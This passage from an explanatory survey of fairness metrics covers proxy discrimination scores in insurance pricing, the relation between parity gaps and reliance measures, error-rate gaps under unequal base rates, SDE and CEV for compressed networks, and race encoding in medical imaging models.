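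All of these models were weak predictors, explaining less than 5% of the variation in missed court dates. The simulations also leave out defendants whom judges detained, since nobody knows whether they would have returned to court.

### Discrimination-free insurance prices

Yang and Dobbie's main model assumes that race adds the same amount to everyone's risk. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proposed the more general averaging formula, which lets the difference between groups vary with the other features. The paper calls μ(x, z) the best-estimate price, μ(x) the unawareness price and h(x) the discrimination-free price.

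The usual reference weights are the groups' shares of all customers, but *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that other weights may be justified, for example to make premiums cover expected claims. Suppose everyone outside Northside costs $80, whatever their group. The average customer then costs $90.40, but the average discrimination-free price is $86.40. To cover the shortfall by changing the weights, the insurer would have to use 20% and 80%. Those are the groups' shares in Northside, so the correction would disappear. Adding $4 to every price would cover the shortfall and keep the correction.

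*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) defines proxy discrimination by comparing two insurers. Both have the same mix of groups, the same mix of features and the same expected claims for every combination of group and features. They differ only in how group and features are associated, such as which groups live where. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it always gives the same prices at both insurers.

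Race-blind pricing fails this test. If a rival's Northside customers were 70% group A and 30% group B, its race-blind price there would be $112 instead of $132, even though no individual's risk had changed. The discrimination-free price would be $112 at both insurers.

This definition is about how an insurer calculates prices, while demographic parity requires prices to be independent of group. Lindholm and colleagues prove that neither condition guarantees the other.

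### Separate scores for proxy discrimination and disparity

In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) give each problem its own score. For a price π(X), the disparity score is:

UF(π) = Var(E[π(X) | Z]) / Var(π(X))

UF stands for demographic unfairness. It is the share of the variation in prices that comes from differences between the groups' average prices.

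The proxy discrimination score, PD, measures how far a set of prices is from the nearest set that avoids proxy discrimination:

1. Fit a model that predicts claims from the permitted features and race.
2. For each customer, calculate the predicted cost as a member of each group.
3. Find the constant and the weights on those predictions that best reproduce the actual prices. The weights must be the same for every customer, cannot be negative and cannot add up to more than 1.
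4. Divide the variance of the remaining differences by the variance of the prices.

In symbols, with constant c and weights v:

PD(π) = min E[(π(X) − c − Σ v_z μ(X, z))²] / Var(π(X))

An auditor can calculate this score even if the pricing model is secret, because the calculation requires only the prices and a separate model of claims. The limit on the weights means an insurer can't exaggerate the effect of a race-linked feature without changing its score.

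The paper's running example has one permitted feature, X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two groups of equal size. The expected claim is 0.5 + X + Z, where Z is the group (0 or 1), so members of group 1 have an expected claim one unit higher than members of group 0 with the same X. The discrimination-free price is always 1 + X. The table applies the paper's formulas to four possible associations between X and group.

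| Share of group 1 among people at X | Race-blind price | Proxy effect | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 + 2X | X − 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 + X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 − 0.5X | 1.25 + 0.5X | 0.25 − 0.5X | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 − X | 1.5 | 0.5 − X | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, high values of X suggest group 1, so the race-blind model doubles the weight on X. Its average prices are 1.17 for group 0 and 1.83 for group 1. Switching to the discrimination-free price would lower PD to zero but only halve the gap between the groups, with averages of 1.33 and 1.67. UF would still be 0.33, because the overall variation in prices would shrink in proportion.

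In the bottom row, high values of X suggest group 0. This inference about group exactly cancels the effect of X, so everyone pays 1.5 and there is no disparity. Averaging race out would create a disparity, with group 0 paying 1.67 on average and group 1 paying 1.33. Lindholm and colleagues warned in 2024 that proxy discrimination can mask disparities as well as worsen them.

PD misses the proxy effects in the last two rows. Its weights can add up to less than 1, so prices that respond too weakly to X count as free of proxy discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues allow this because charging everyone the same price does not discriminate between customers. But race-blind pricing still fails their 2024 definition in these cases, because the prices would change if the association between X and group changed. They mention a stricter version of PD for race-blind prices, which has no constant and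 requires the weights to add up to exactly 1. This version raises PD in the third row from 0 to 1. An auditor who wants to know whether a race-blind model infers race should use it.

### Ethnicity in a motor insurer's prices

The 2026 paper also examines car insurance policies from an unnamed multinational insurer. The data date from around the turn of the century and include 41,608 claims over 165,511 years of cover. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity for monitoring but did not use it to set prices. Lindholm and colleagues replaced the five ethnic categories with numbers. Group 1 made 36 claims per 100 years of cover, while the other groups made between 23 and 26.

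They used neural networks to predict claims and compared three sets of prices:

| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate (uses ethnicity) | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Race-blind | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

Proxy discrimination accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in race-blind prices. Removing it lowers the disparity score by about a sixth, so most of the disparity comes from other sources.

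The effect was much larger for some customers, and strongest for group 1 drivers aged around 20. The race-blind model's predictions were up to 0.06 claims a year higher than the nearest price without proxy discrimination, when the average for all customers was 0.25.

Lindholm and colleagues traced the effect to individual features by measuring how much of the remaining difference between prices each one explained. The largest contributor was a feature with five levels, whose name they withheld for commercial reasons. About 17% of group 1 was at level 3, compared with less than 2% of every other group. Given the group sizes, roughly two-thirds of the drivers at that level belonged to group 1, which made up only 9% of the portfolio. Some features had negative contributions, meaning they reduced proxy discrimination.

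An actuary can act on such results. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) complain in *Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination* that standard fairness metrics use abstract units and do not show which segments of customers are affected. UF and PD also use abstract units, but the proxy effect for an individual customer is an amount of money or a number of claims.

### Objections

One objection is that the insurer or court must collect data on race and use it in training, which may itself be unlawful. Yang and Dobbie reply that their models use race only to stop it from affecting predictions, and that two people who differ only in race get the same score. They also concede that they cannot completely remove the proxy effects of race without data on it. Partial data may be enough, however, because the multi-task network can learn from a portfolio in which only some customers have disclosed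 the protected attribute. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses cases where the insurer has only a privacy-protected version of the attribute.

A harder problem is that the method needs a prediction for every combination of features and race, including rare ones. Suppose Northside had 1,000 customers and only two belonged to group A. The race-blind price would give the estimated cost for group A a weight of 0.2%, but the averaged-out price would give it a weight of 70%. If that estimate were $50 too high, the race-blind price would be 10 cents too high and the averaged-out price would be $35 too high. The problem is worst where the group that is larger overall is rare.

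A model can fill such gaps by assuming that the difference between groups is similar to the difference where both are present, as Yang and Dobbie's linear model does. If Northside had no group A customers, its averaged-out price would depend entirely on that assumption, and more data from the same segregated city would not change this.

The measure also depends on which other features the analyst has. Group B customers in Northside might cost more only because they drive farther. If the insurer recorded mileage, the cost difference between otherwise similar customers would disappear, and so would the proxy effect. Lindholm and colleagues show that an accurate race-blind price has a PD of zero whenever race adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known. This can happen even if some of those features reveal race almost perfectly. A large proxy effect may therefore be a reason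 to look for a missing risk factor.

Finally, groups may still receive different average predictions after the analyst averages race out. If Black defendants are more likely to have criminal records, their average predicted risk will be higher. Yang and Dobbie consider such gaps acceptable under their definition, but acknowledge that the records themselves may reflect discrimination. They know of no systematic way to correct for this. Training only on white defendants changes how much weight the model gives a record, but it doesn't remove unjustified arrests from the data.

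An insurer could go further and adjust prices until every group had the same price distribution. Lindholm and colleagues point out that the usual adjustments use each customer's group, so two people with identical permitted features could pay different prices because of their race. *A Scalable toolbox* (2025) separates the goal of similar premiums across groups, which it calls "solidarity", from the goal of premiums based only on true risk factors, which it calls "causality". Averaging race out serves causality, and an insurer that also wants solidarity has to decide how much direct use of race it will accept.

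## Why do reliance scores, error-rate gaps and symmetric-difference measures disagree?

Reliance scores and disparity metrics measure different things, use different scales and compare a model with different alternatives, so a disagreement between them doesn't usually mean that someone has miscalculated. For example, an insurer can remove all proxy discrimination from its prices and still charge one racial group more on average. A bank can approve equal shares of two groups while relying heavily on a proxy for race. Error-rate gaps also depend on how common the outcome is in each group.

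### Gaps are net and reliance is usually gross

Suppose a lender runs its model on 100 applicants, then removes a proxy and runs it again. The model approves 50 people each time, but without the proxy, 20 people lose their approval and 20 others gain it. The approval rate stays the same even though 40 people get a different decision.

Call the set of people approved with the proxy A and the set approved without it B. The people on whom the two versions disagree form the symmetric difference of the sets, written A △ B. Everyone in A is either in both sets or only in A, and likewise for B, so:

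P(A) − P(B) = P(only A) − P(only B)

P(A △ B) = P(only A) + P(only B)

The first line subtracts what the second adds, and therefore:

|P(A) − P(B)| ≤ P(A △ B)

The two sides are equal only if every change goes in the same direction. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.40.

Removing a proxy can change decisions without moving the demographic parity gap, because the changes can cancel out within each group and between groups. For example, if removing the proxy raised both groups' approval rates by 10 points, the gap would stay the same. The gap can move by at most the share of decisions that change in one group plus the share that change in the other. If the gap is 30 points and removing zip code changes 4% of decisions in each group, zip code accounts for at most 8 of the 30 points. The same limit applies to the false positive rate gap if the auditor counts only people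 who did not have the outcome.

The auditor needs the share of decisions that change in each group when the proxy is removed, because a figure for the whole population can hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants, and the lender refuses all of them because of the proxy but would otherwise approve them all. Removing the proxy changes only 5% of all decisions but raises the group's approval rate from 0% to 100%.

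Datta and colleagues define influence for classifiers as the probability that a decision changes in either direction, so it is a gross measure. Yeom and colleagues' version for regression squares each change, which also removes its direction. Other reliance scores are net. Adler and colleagues' original score is a loss of accuracy, so a correct prediction that becomes wrong cancels a wrong one that becomes correct. The proxy effect on insurance prices is also net if an analyst averages it over customers. In the Northside example, +$20 for a fifth of the customers and −$5 for the rest average to zero.

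*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) measures net and gross differences together. To test a model for sex discrimination, it pairs each woman in the data with a different man so that the total difference in features is as small as possible. It then counts two "flipsets": women with a favorable decision whose counterparts have an unfavorable one, and women in the opposite position. Because each man appears in exactly one pair, the difference in size between the flipsets equals the difference between the numbers of women and men with favorable decisions, so the flipsets are the same size exactly when demographic parity holds. This is true of any one-to-one pairing, so the choice of pairs affects the sizes of the flipsets but not the difference between them.

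One test used artificial data on job applicants' experience and hair length, and a model trained to hire men and women at equal rates. The model hired 27% of men and 30% of women. Of 10,000 women, it hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected, and rejected 715 whose counterparts it hired. The net difference is 500 women and the gross difference is 1,930. The net difference is 5 points, rather than the 3-point gap in hiring rates, because a neural network chose the counterparts and only approximated the best pairing. The 715 rejected women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model was using hair length as a proxy for sex, which helped long-haired applicants and hurt short-haired ones.

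Net and gross counts can also agree. The same team used the Chicago police data to build a model that was deliberately biased by giving extra weight to drug arrests. It rated 1,290 Black people high risk whose white counterparts it rated low risk, and only four low risk whose white counterparts it rated high risk. Nearly every change went in one direction, so a parity gap would have shown almost the whole effect. But among people the police department itself had scored as high risk, the flipsets contained 216 and 102 Black people, for a net difference of 114 and a gross count of 318.

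Many different sets of changed predictions can produce the same gap. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained a neural network on each of five datasets and then applied several methods for reducing its disparities, tuned to similar accuracy and fairness. On the COMPAS data, the five methods that aimed at demographic parity each changed between 14% and 31% of predictions. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. The methods also reached parity at different rates of favorable predictions. On the Adult data, where the groups were men and women, the rate was about 9% with one method and about 17% with another.

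Their results also show that measuring reliance by deleting a feature and retraining can mislead. On the COMPAS data, one method changed an average of 16.5% of predictions per run, but only 1.5% of people had their prediction changed in all ten runs. Much of the symmetric difference can therefore come from randomness in training. An auditor should first measure how often two training runs with the same features give different predictions.

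### Unequal base rates create error gaps

Error-rate gaps can arise even if the same feature value indicates the same risk in every group. Suppose a model uses one feature, which is either high or low, and flags everyone with a high value. In both groups, the outcome happens to 60% of people with a high value and 20% of people with a low one. The groups differ only in the share of people with a high value, which is 60% in group A and 30% in group B.

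| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, outcome happens | 360 | 180 |
| Flagged, outcome does not happen | 240 | 120 |
| Not flagged, outcome happens | 80 | 140 |
| Not flagged, outcome does not happen | 320 | 560 |
| Base rate | 44% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 240 / 560 = 43% | 120 / 680 = 18% |
| False negative rate | 80 / 440 = 18% | 140 / 320 = 44% |

The model wrongly flags members of group A more than twice as often, and misses members of group B more than twice as often. Predictive parity still holds, because 60% of the people flagged in each group have the outcome.

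The pattern doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let h be the share of a group with a high value, and let a and b be the chances of the outcome for people with high and low values. Then:

FPR = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)(1 − b)]

FNR = (1 − h)b / [ha + (1 − h)b]

If a and b are the same in both groups and lie strictly between 0 and 1, a larger h always means a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

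Reliance measures disagree about this model. The proxy effect is zero, because group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the feature is known. The feature is not a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition either, since it predicts equally well within each group. But the feature is associated with race and determines the output, so the model's use of it can count as proxy use. If the groups are equal in size, Adler and colleagues' method would have to change the feature for 15% of people to remove all information about race from it, and each change would reverse a decision.

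A model that has only this feature cannot equalize the two groups' error rates without ignoring the feature. Suppose the model flags a share q of people with high values and a share r of people with low ones. Among people to whom the outcome does not happen, 43% of group A and 18% of group B have high values. The false positive rates are therefore 0.43q + 0.57r for group A and 0.18q + 0.82r for group B, which are equal only if q = r.

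With access to race, the model can equalize both error rates. For example, it can flag 79% of people in group A with high values and none with low values, while flagging everyone in group B with high values and 20% of those with low values. The false positive rate is then 34% in each group, and the false negative rate is 35% in each. This removes the large error gaps, but a model that had no proxy effect now uses race directly. Members of group B are more likely to be flagged than members of group A with the same feature value, and the share of wrong predictions rises from 29% to 34%.

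Hamman and Dutta show exactly how the disparity metrics overlap. They express each gap as an amount of information about race, in bits, and divide it into parts:

- Parity gap = information found only in the prediction + information shared by prediction and outcome
- Equalized odds gap = information found only in the prediction + synergy
- Predictive parity gap = information found only in the outcome + synergy

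Synergy is information about race that the prediction and the outcome provide together but neither provides alone. No part can be negative. The first four rows of the table are the paper's examples, each with two groups of equal size, and the last row applies the paper's formulas to the high-low model.

| Case | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model approves one group only; outcomes are unrelated to race | 1 | 1 | 0 |
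| Predictions are perfect; outcomes match race 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| The model approves qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictions are unrelated to race; outcomes match race 90% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| The model flags everyone with a high value | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the last row, only 0.011 of the 0.067 bits in the parity gap are shared with the outcome. The rest comes from the cutoff. A high value raises the chance of the outcome from 20% to 60%, but it raises the chance of being flagged from 0% to 100%. As a result, a 12-point difference between the groups' base rates becomes a 30-point difference in their flag rates. If the model reported the probabilities instead of flags, its average predictions for the two groups would differ by 12 points, the same as their base rates.

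Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for unequal base rates before relying on demographic parity. The same check is sensible for error-rate gaps, but a gap is not harmless just because base rates differ. The recorded outcome may be biased, as with arrests, which would bias the base rates too.

### A price that fails every disparity test

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that violates all three conditions without any proxy discrimination. A customer has two permitted features, X₁ and X₂, and a protected characteristic, D. Each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X₁ and X₂ are independent, but D has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂. The insurer charges X₁, which equals expected claims, and the variance of claims is 1 + X₂².

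D has no effect on claims once X₁ and X₂ are known, so the insurer gains nothing by inferring D. But the price is correlated with D, which violates demographic parity. The correlation remains among customers with the same claims, which violates equalized odds. Predictive parity also fails because, among customers who pay the same price, the spread of claims depends on X₂ and therefore on D.

The failure of predictive parity is less serious than it sounds. At any given price, average claims are the same whatever the value of D, so no group pays too much on average. Predictive parity fails only because Lindholm and colleagues apply it to the whole distribution of claims, and they acknowledge that weaker forms of the conditions might suit insurance better.

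They also argue, incorrectly, that demographic parity would force this insurer to charge everyone the same price. The insurer could use X₂ as well. The combination 9X₁ − X₂ has no correlation with D, since 9 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 0, and with bell curves like these, no correlation means independence. The best price based on this combination is (81X₁ − 9X₂) / 82, and its correlation with the original price is 0.99. The table compares the two prices using the disparity score (UF) and proxy discrimination score (PD) that the same team proposed in 2026.

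| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.010 | 0 |
| (81X₁ − 9X₂) / 82 | 0 | 0.012 |

The second price achieves parity by using X₂, which has no effect on expected claims and is useful only because it reveals D. Each price passes the test that the other fails, but an auditor who reports only pass or fail would miss that the two prices are almost identical and the amounts involved are tiny.

### The same gap can be a large number or a small one

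Gaps and association scores also use different scales, even when they describe the same facts. Yeom and colleagues derived an identity that converts one to the other when the protected attribute Z has two values.

Let π be the share of people with Z = 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average predictions for the two groups. The covariance between prediction and race is:

Cov(Ŷ, Z) = πm₁ − π[πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀] = π(1 − π)(m₁ − m₀)

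Since π(1 − π) is the variance of Z, the covariance is Var(Z) times the gap. Putting this into the formula for association, Cov(Ŷ, Z)² / [Var(Ŷ) × Var(Z)], gives:

Asc(Ŷ, Z) = (m₁ − m₀)² × Var(Z) / Var(Ŷ)

In the high-low example, the gap is 0.30. If the groups are equal in size, Var(Z) is 0.25 and the model flags 45% of people overall, so Var(Ŷ) is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The association is then 0.30² × 0.25 / 0.2475, or about 0.09. The table shows how the association changes with the rates and group sizes.

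| Positive predictions in each group | Share of people in each group | Gap | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 100 points | 1 |
| 60% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 30 points | 0.09 |
| 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% | 20 points | 0.04 |
| 60% / 30% | 5% / 95% | 30 points | 0.02 |
| 4% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 3 points | 0.009 |

Squaring makes moderate gaps look small. Association also shrinks when one group is small, even if the gap its members experience stays the same. In the last row, association is close to zero although one group is four times as likely to get a positive prediction.

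The identity also shows that any parity gap implies some proxy use. Yeom and colleagues allow a component to include every term in full, so the whole model counts as a component, with an influence of 1. If the groups' average predictions differ, the model's association with race is above zero, so it has proxy use for some positive ε.

This implication is weak because ε can be tiny. With the threshold at 0.05 and equal groups whose rates lie symmetrically around 50%, the model as a whole could have a gap of up to 22 percentage points and still pass. The search would then find proxy use only if some smaller component had a stronger association and enough influence.

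Conversely, proxy use does not imply a parity gap. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each equal race plus their own random noise, with the same variance as race, and the model predicts X₁ − X₂. Race cancels out, so there is no parity gap. Yet the component X₁ has an association of 0.5 with race and an influence of 1, which is strong proxy use by any of the thresholds discussed so far.

Whether this should worry anyone is debatable, since the final prediction is pure noise and reveals nothing about race. Yeom and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which a police department tries to fix a discriminatory model by arbitrarily picking some people from the disadvantaged group and lowering their scores until both groups have the same average. Everyone else in that group is no better off, and the adjusted model still contains the original as a component.

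Mougan Navarro says that demographic parity cannot detect proxy discrimination. Under Yeom and colleagues' definition, that is true only when the model satisfies parity. A model that violates parity must use some proxy, though the violation does not show where in the model the proxy is or whether using it is justified.

Disparity metrics have scale problems too. Many audits with several groups report only the gap between the most and least favored ones, so a very small group can determine the result. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a model trained on COMPAS data had an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the highest possible value. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 test records, which together contained only 8 of the 1,235 records, lowered it to 0.296. A reliance score averaged over all the records would hardly change if those eight were removed.

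Statistical thresholds can also change the result. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* examined premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. All 34 failed a test of conditional demographic parity, because drivers in minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white zip codes with comparable risk. The usual test for proxy discrimination did not flag any of the insurers.

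That test fits two regressions to an insurer's prices, one with race and one without, and checks whether the weight on a rating factor shifts. The uncertainty of the shift is:

Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2Cov(b₁, b₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the two estimates of the weight. The usual formula leaves out the last term, which amounts to assuming that the estimates are independent. But both regressions use the same prices, so the estimates tend to rise and fall together, and the usual formula overstates the uncertainty. With the correct formula, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 insurers, and for 16 it also exceeded the study's threshold for size. The same prices therefore produced counts of 0, 34 and 16. The data describe zip codes rather than individual drivers and rely on estimates of race, so they are better evidence about the test than about any particular insurer.

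### Symmetric distance error measures a shift between kinds of error

Two other scores, symmetric distance error (SDE) and combined error variance (CEV), are easy to confuse with error-rate gaps and the symmetric difference. Blakeney, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) designed them in *Measure Twice, Cut Once* to compare a compressed neural network with its original. Engineers compress a network, for example by deleting some of its connections, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Compression may barely change overall accuracy while making the network much worse at recognizing certain classes, such as particular kinds of object.

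For each class, the analyst calculates the relative change in each error rate:

x = (new FPR − original FPR) / original FPR

y = (new FNR − original FNR) / original FNR

If x and y are the coordinates of a point on a graph, balanced changes lie on the diagonal line where x = y. The distance from a point to that line is |x − y| / √2. Blakeney and colleagues drop the constant √2 and average over the n classes:

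SDE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

A high SDE means that the new model has shifted toward false positives in some classes and toward false negatives in others. CEV measures how widely the classes are scattered around the average change:

CEV = (1/n) Σ [(xᵢ − x̄)² + (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

| Change from the original model | SDE | CEV |
|---|---|---|
| Both error rates double in every class | 0 | 0 |
| Both error rates double in half of the classes and stay the same in the rest | 0 | 0.5 |
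| There are two classes; for one of them, the FPR doubles and the FNR halves | 1.5 | 1.125 |

Both measures give equal changes a score of zero, whatever their size, so a model that makes twice as many mistakes of every kind gets a perfect score. The scores show how evenly errors have changed, but an analyst has to check separately whether they have increased.

With only two classes, CEV gives no information beyond SDE. A false positive for one class is a false negative for the other, so x and y swap between the classes, and CEV always equals half the square of SDE. This matters for the simplest racial audits, which usually concern yes-or-no decisions.

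SDE can be zero even when two versions of a model disagree about many people, so despite its name, it is not the size of a symmetric difference. If 50 of the 100 applicants in the earlier example would repay, each version could wrongly approve 10 people and wrongly refuse 10, but make these mistakes about entirely different people. The versions would then disagree about 40 applicants, but their error rates would be the same, so SDE would be zero. SDE is always zero when two models agree about everyone, because their error rates are identical.

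An image-recognition experiment by Blakeney and colleagues shows the difference with real models. They pruned a network to compress it, with or without "distillation", which trains the smaller network to imitate the original. They then counted the images for which the compressed models' most common label differed from the original models', which is a symmetric difference.

| Method | Accuracy | Images with a changed label | SDE | CEV |
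|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone | 77.2% | 887 | 0.267 | 0.0093 |
| Pruning with attention-based distillation | 78.1% | 909 | 0.193 | 0.0043 |
| Pruning with attention-based and standard distillation | 77.1% | 742 | 0.132 | 0.0019 |

The first and last methods are almost equally accurate, but the last has half the SDE of the first. The middle method changed more labels than pruning alone but had a lower SDE. The scores and the count of changed labels do generally agree across ten methods, as Blakeney and colleagues report, but the middle row shows that one cannot replace the other.

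### Classes are not racial groups

The classes in that experiment were categories of image, so the results are not evidence about race. Early research on compression often used classes of this kind. *FairGRAPE* (2022), which proposes a pruning method for face-classification models, notes that earlier studies measured bias between output categories. It treats a model's effects on categories and on demographic groups as separate problems.

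Blakeney and colleagues suggest a version for groups, which compares one model's error rates for a group with its error rates for the whole test set, instead of comparing two models. They tried it on *Titanic* passenger data, grouped by sex, and on a model that identifies celebrities' hair color, grouped by several labels, including "pale skin". Neither test used race, and they note that a person without the "pale skin" label does not necessarily have dark skin.

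The group version has the same limitation. A model might have a false positive rate of 10% overall and 20% for Black applicants, and a false negative rate of 15% overall and 30% for Black applicants. Both rates are then twice as high for Black applicants, so SDE is zero even though equalized odds is badly violated. In the high-low example, the error rates move in opposite directions and SDE is large, at 0.85 for group A and 0.90 for group B if the groups are equal in size.

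Comparing a group with the whole test set also produces smaller differences for large groups, because they make up most of the average. In the hair-color test, SDE was 0.0465 for people with the "pale skin" label and 0.0021 for everyone else. The model was still slightly more accurate for people with the label, at 92.2% compared with 92.1%, so their higher SDE does not mean that it served them worse.

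The *Titanic* results are another reason for caution. Blakeney and colleagues conclude that their scores conform to established fairness metrics, but the two can rank models differently. A gradient-boosted model had a lower SDE for men than a neural network (0.010 compared with 0.115), but a higher score on an existing measure of differences in false negative rates (0.51 compared with 0.46).

*Biased Heritage* (2025) calculated SDE and CEV by apparent race. The study trained 198 models to recognize facial expressions, using photographs sampled to create different biases. Another model estimated the race and gender of each person pictured. Some experiments over- or underrepresented one group in every expression, while others did so only in certain expressions, for example by using only white faces for "angry".

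Across all the experiments, SDE had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the strength of the link between group and expression in the training data, and a version of the demographic parity gap had one of 0.70. But in the experiments that varied only the number of photographs of each group, SDE and CEV were almost unrelated to the imbalance, while a measure based on each group's rate of correct answers had a correlation of 0.83. This is probably because a model with few examples of a group makes more errors of both kinds for that group, and SDE doesn't count equal changes in the two error rates.

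A model could learn from the link between group and expression to use race as a clue. The study measured this link in the data, but not the models' reliance on it. No published study appears to have calculated both SDE by racial group and a score for proxy reliance, so it is unknown how closely the two track each other in practice.

### Which findings can coexist?

The table covers pairs of findings that an auditor might report about the same model, or about a model before and after a change.

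| One finding | Another finding | Can both be true? | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a proxy changes many decisions | The parity gap stays the same | Yes | 20 applicants gain approval and 20 lose it |
| Removing a proxy changes few decisions in every group | The parity gap changes a lot | No | The gap can change by at most the sum of the groups' shares |
| Removing a proxy changes few decisions overall | The parity gap changes a lot | Yes | The changes fall on a small group |
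| There is no parity gap | The model has strong proxy use | Yes | Masked use at the bank, or the model X₁ − X₂ |
| There is a parity gap | A linear model has no proxy use at any threshold | No | The whole model is a proxy for some ε above zero |
| The parity gap is 20 points | A linear model has no proxy use with ε at 0.05 | Yes | The association can be as low as 0.04 |
| Error-rate gaps are large | The proxy effect is zero | Yes | The high-low feature predicts equally well in both groups |
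| Equalized odds holds | The model uses race directly | Yes | Different flagging rules for groups A and B |
| Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all fail | There is no proxy discrimination | Yes | The insurance price X₁ |
| Two models disagree about many people | SDE is zero | Yes | The same number of errors falls on different people |
| Two models agree about everyone | SDE is above zero | No | Their error rates are identical |
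| Both error rates are twice as high for one racial group as overall | SDE for that group is zero | Yes | SDE ignores equal changes |

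## Do medical image models that encode race also make unequal errors?

Most medical image models that researchers have tested encode race, and many also make unequal errors across racial groups. The evidence that the encoding causes this inequality is mixed.

Concern about unequal errors grew in 2021, when Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that chest X-ray classifiers wrongly labeled patients from under-served groups, including Black patients, as healthy more often than other patients. Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so it was unclear how a model could treat racial groups differently.

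*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), offered a possible explanation the same year. The team trained neural networks that predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build combined gave 0.65, so these obvious explanations did not account for the networks' accuracy. In most cases a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, so cropping out one revealing region would not stop a model from predicting race.

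Not all medical images reveal race this clearly. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and generalized poorly to other institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

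### What a probe can show

Those networks were trained to predict race, so their success shows that X-rays have high proxy capacity. To find out whether a network trained to detect disease also encodes race, researchers use a probe, as with language models. The disease network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its final layer combines those numbers into a prediction. Researchers freeze the network, replace the final layer with a probe that learns to predict race, and report the probe's AUC on new patients.

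Banerjee and colleagues found that a probe on a disease model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The same type of network reached 0.95 when they trained it to predict race directly.

A high probe score shows that race is available to the final layer, but not that the final layer uses it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that two tasks can combine the same numbers in unrelated ways. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, x₁ = D + R and x₂ = D − R, where D is a sign of disease and R is an independent sign of race. The final layer adds them to get 2D, which cancels out R, but the probe can subtract them to get 2R and predict race perfectly.

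A high score does not show that the network learned about race during training. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Glocker and colleagues found about as much encoding of race in disease models as in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. The representation may also contain only signs of disease, which will predict race to some extent if the disease is more common in one racial group.

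### Do models that encode more race have larger error gaps?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of this question, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, which appeared in a journal in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes, six training algorithms, 12 settings and three random seeds.

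For each model, Yang and colleagues used a probe to measure encoding and then measured the gap in the error that would leave a sick patient untreated. For the label "No Finding", which means that the X-ray looks healthy, this error is a false positive. For a disease, it is a false negative. They report these correlations between encoding and the size of the gap:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation |
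|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but only one concerns race alone. The published p-values imply that each was calculated from roughly 25 to 35 models, far fewer than the reported total.

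Models that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger gaps in detecting effusion, with a correlation of 0.71 across models. This does not show that encoding caused the gaps, because a training setting could affect both. Differences in encoding account for about half of the variation in the gap across models, so a model that encodes race strongly can still have a small gap. Even if a model's gap is large, the correlation does not show how much of it would remain if the model could not use race.

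*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes a more direct test, which is to train versions of a model that encode an attribute to different degrees and check whether the fairness measures change with the encoding. The study trained its chest X-ray models on a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health that does not record race, so it could not use them to test the effect of encoding race.

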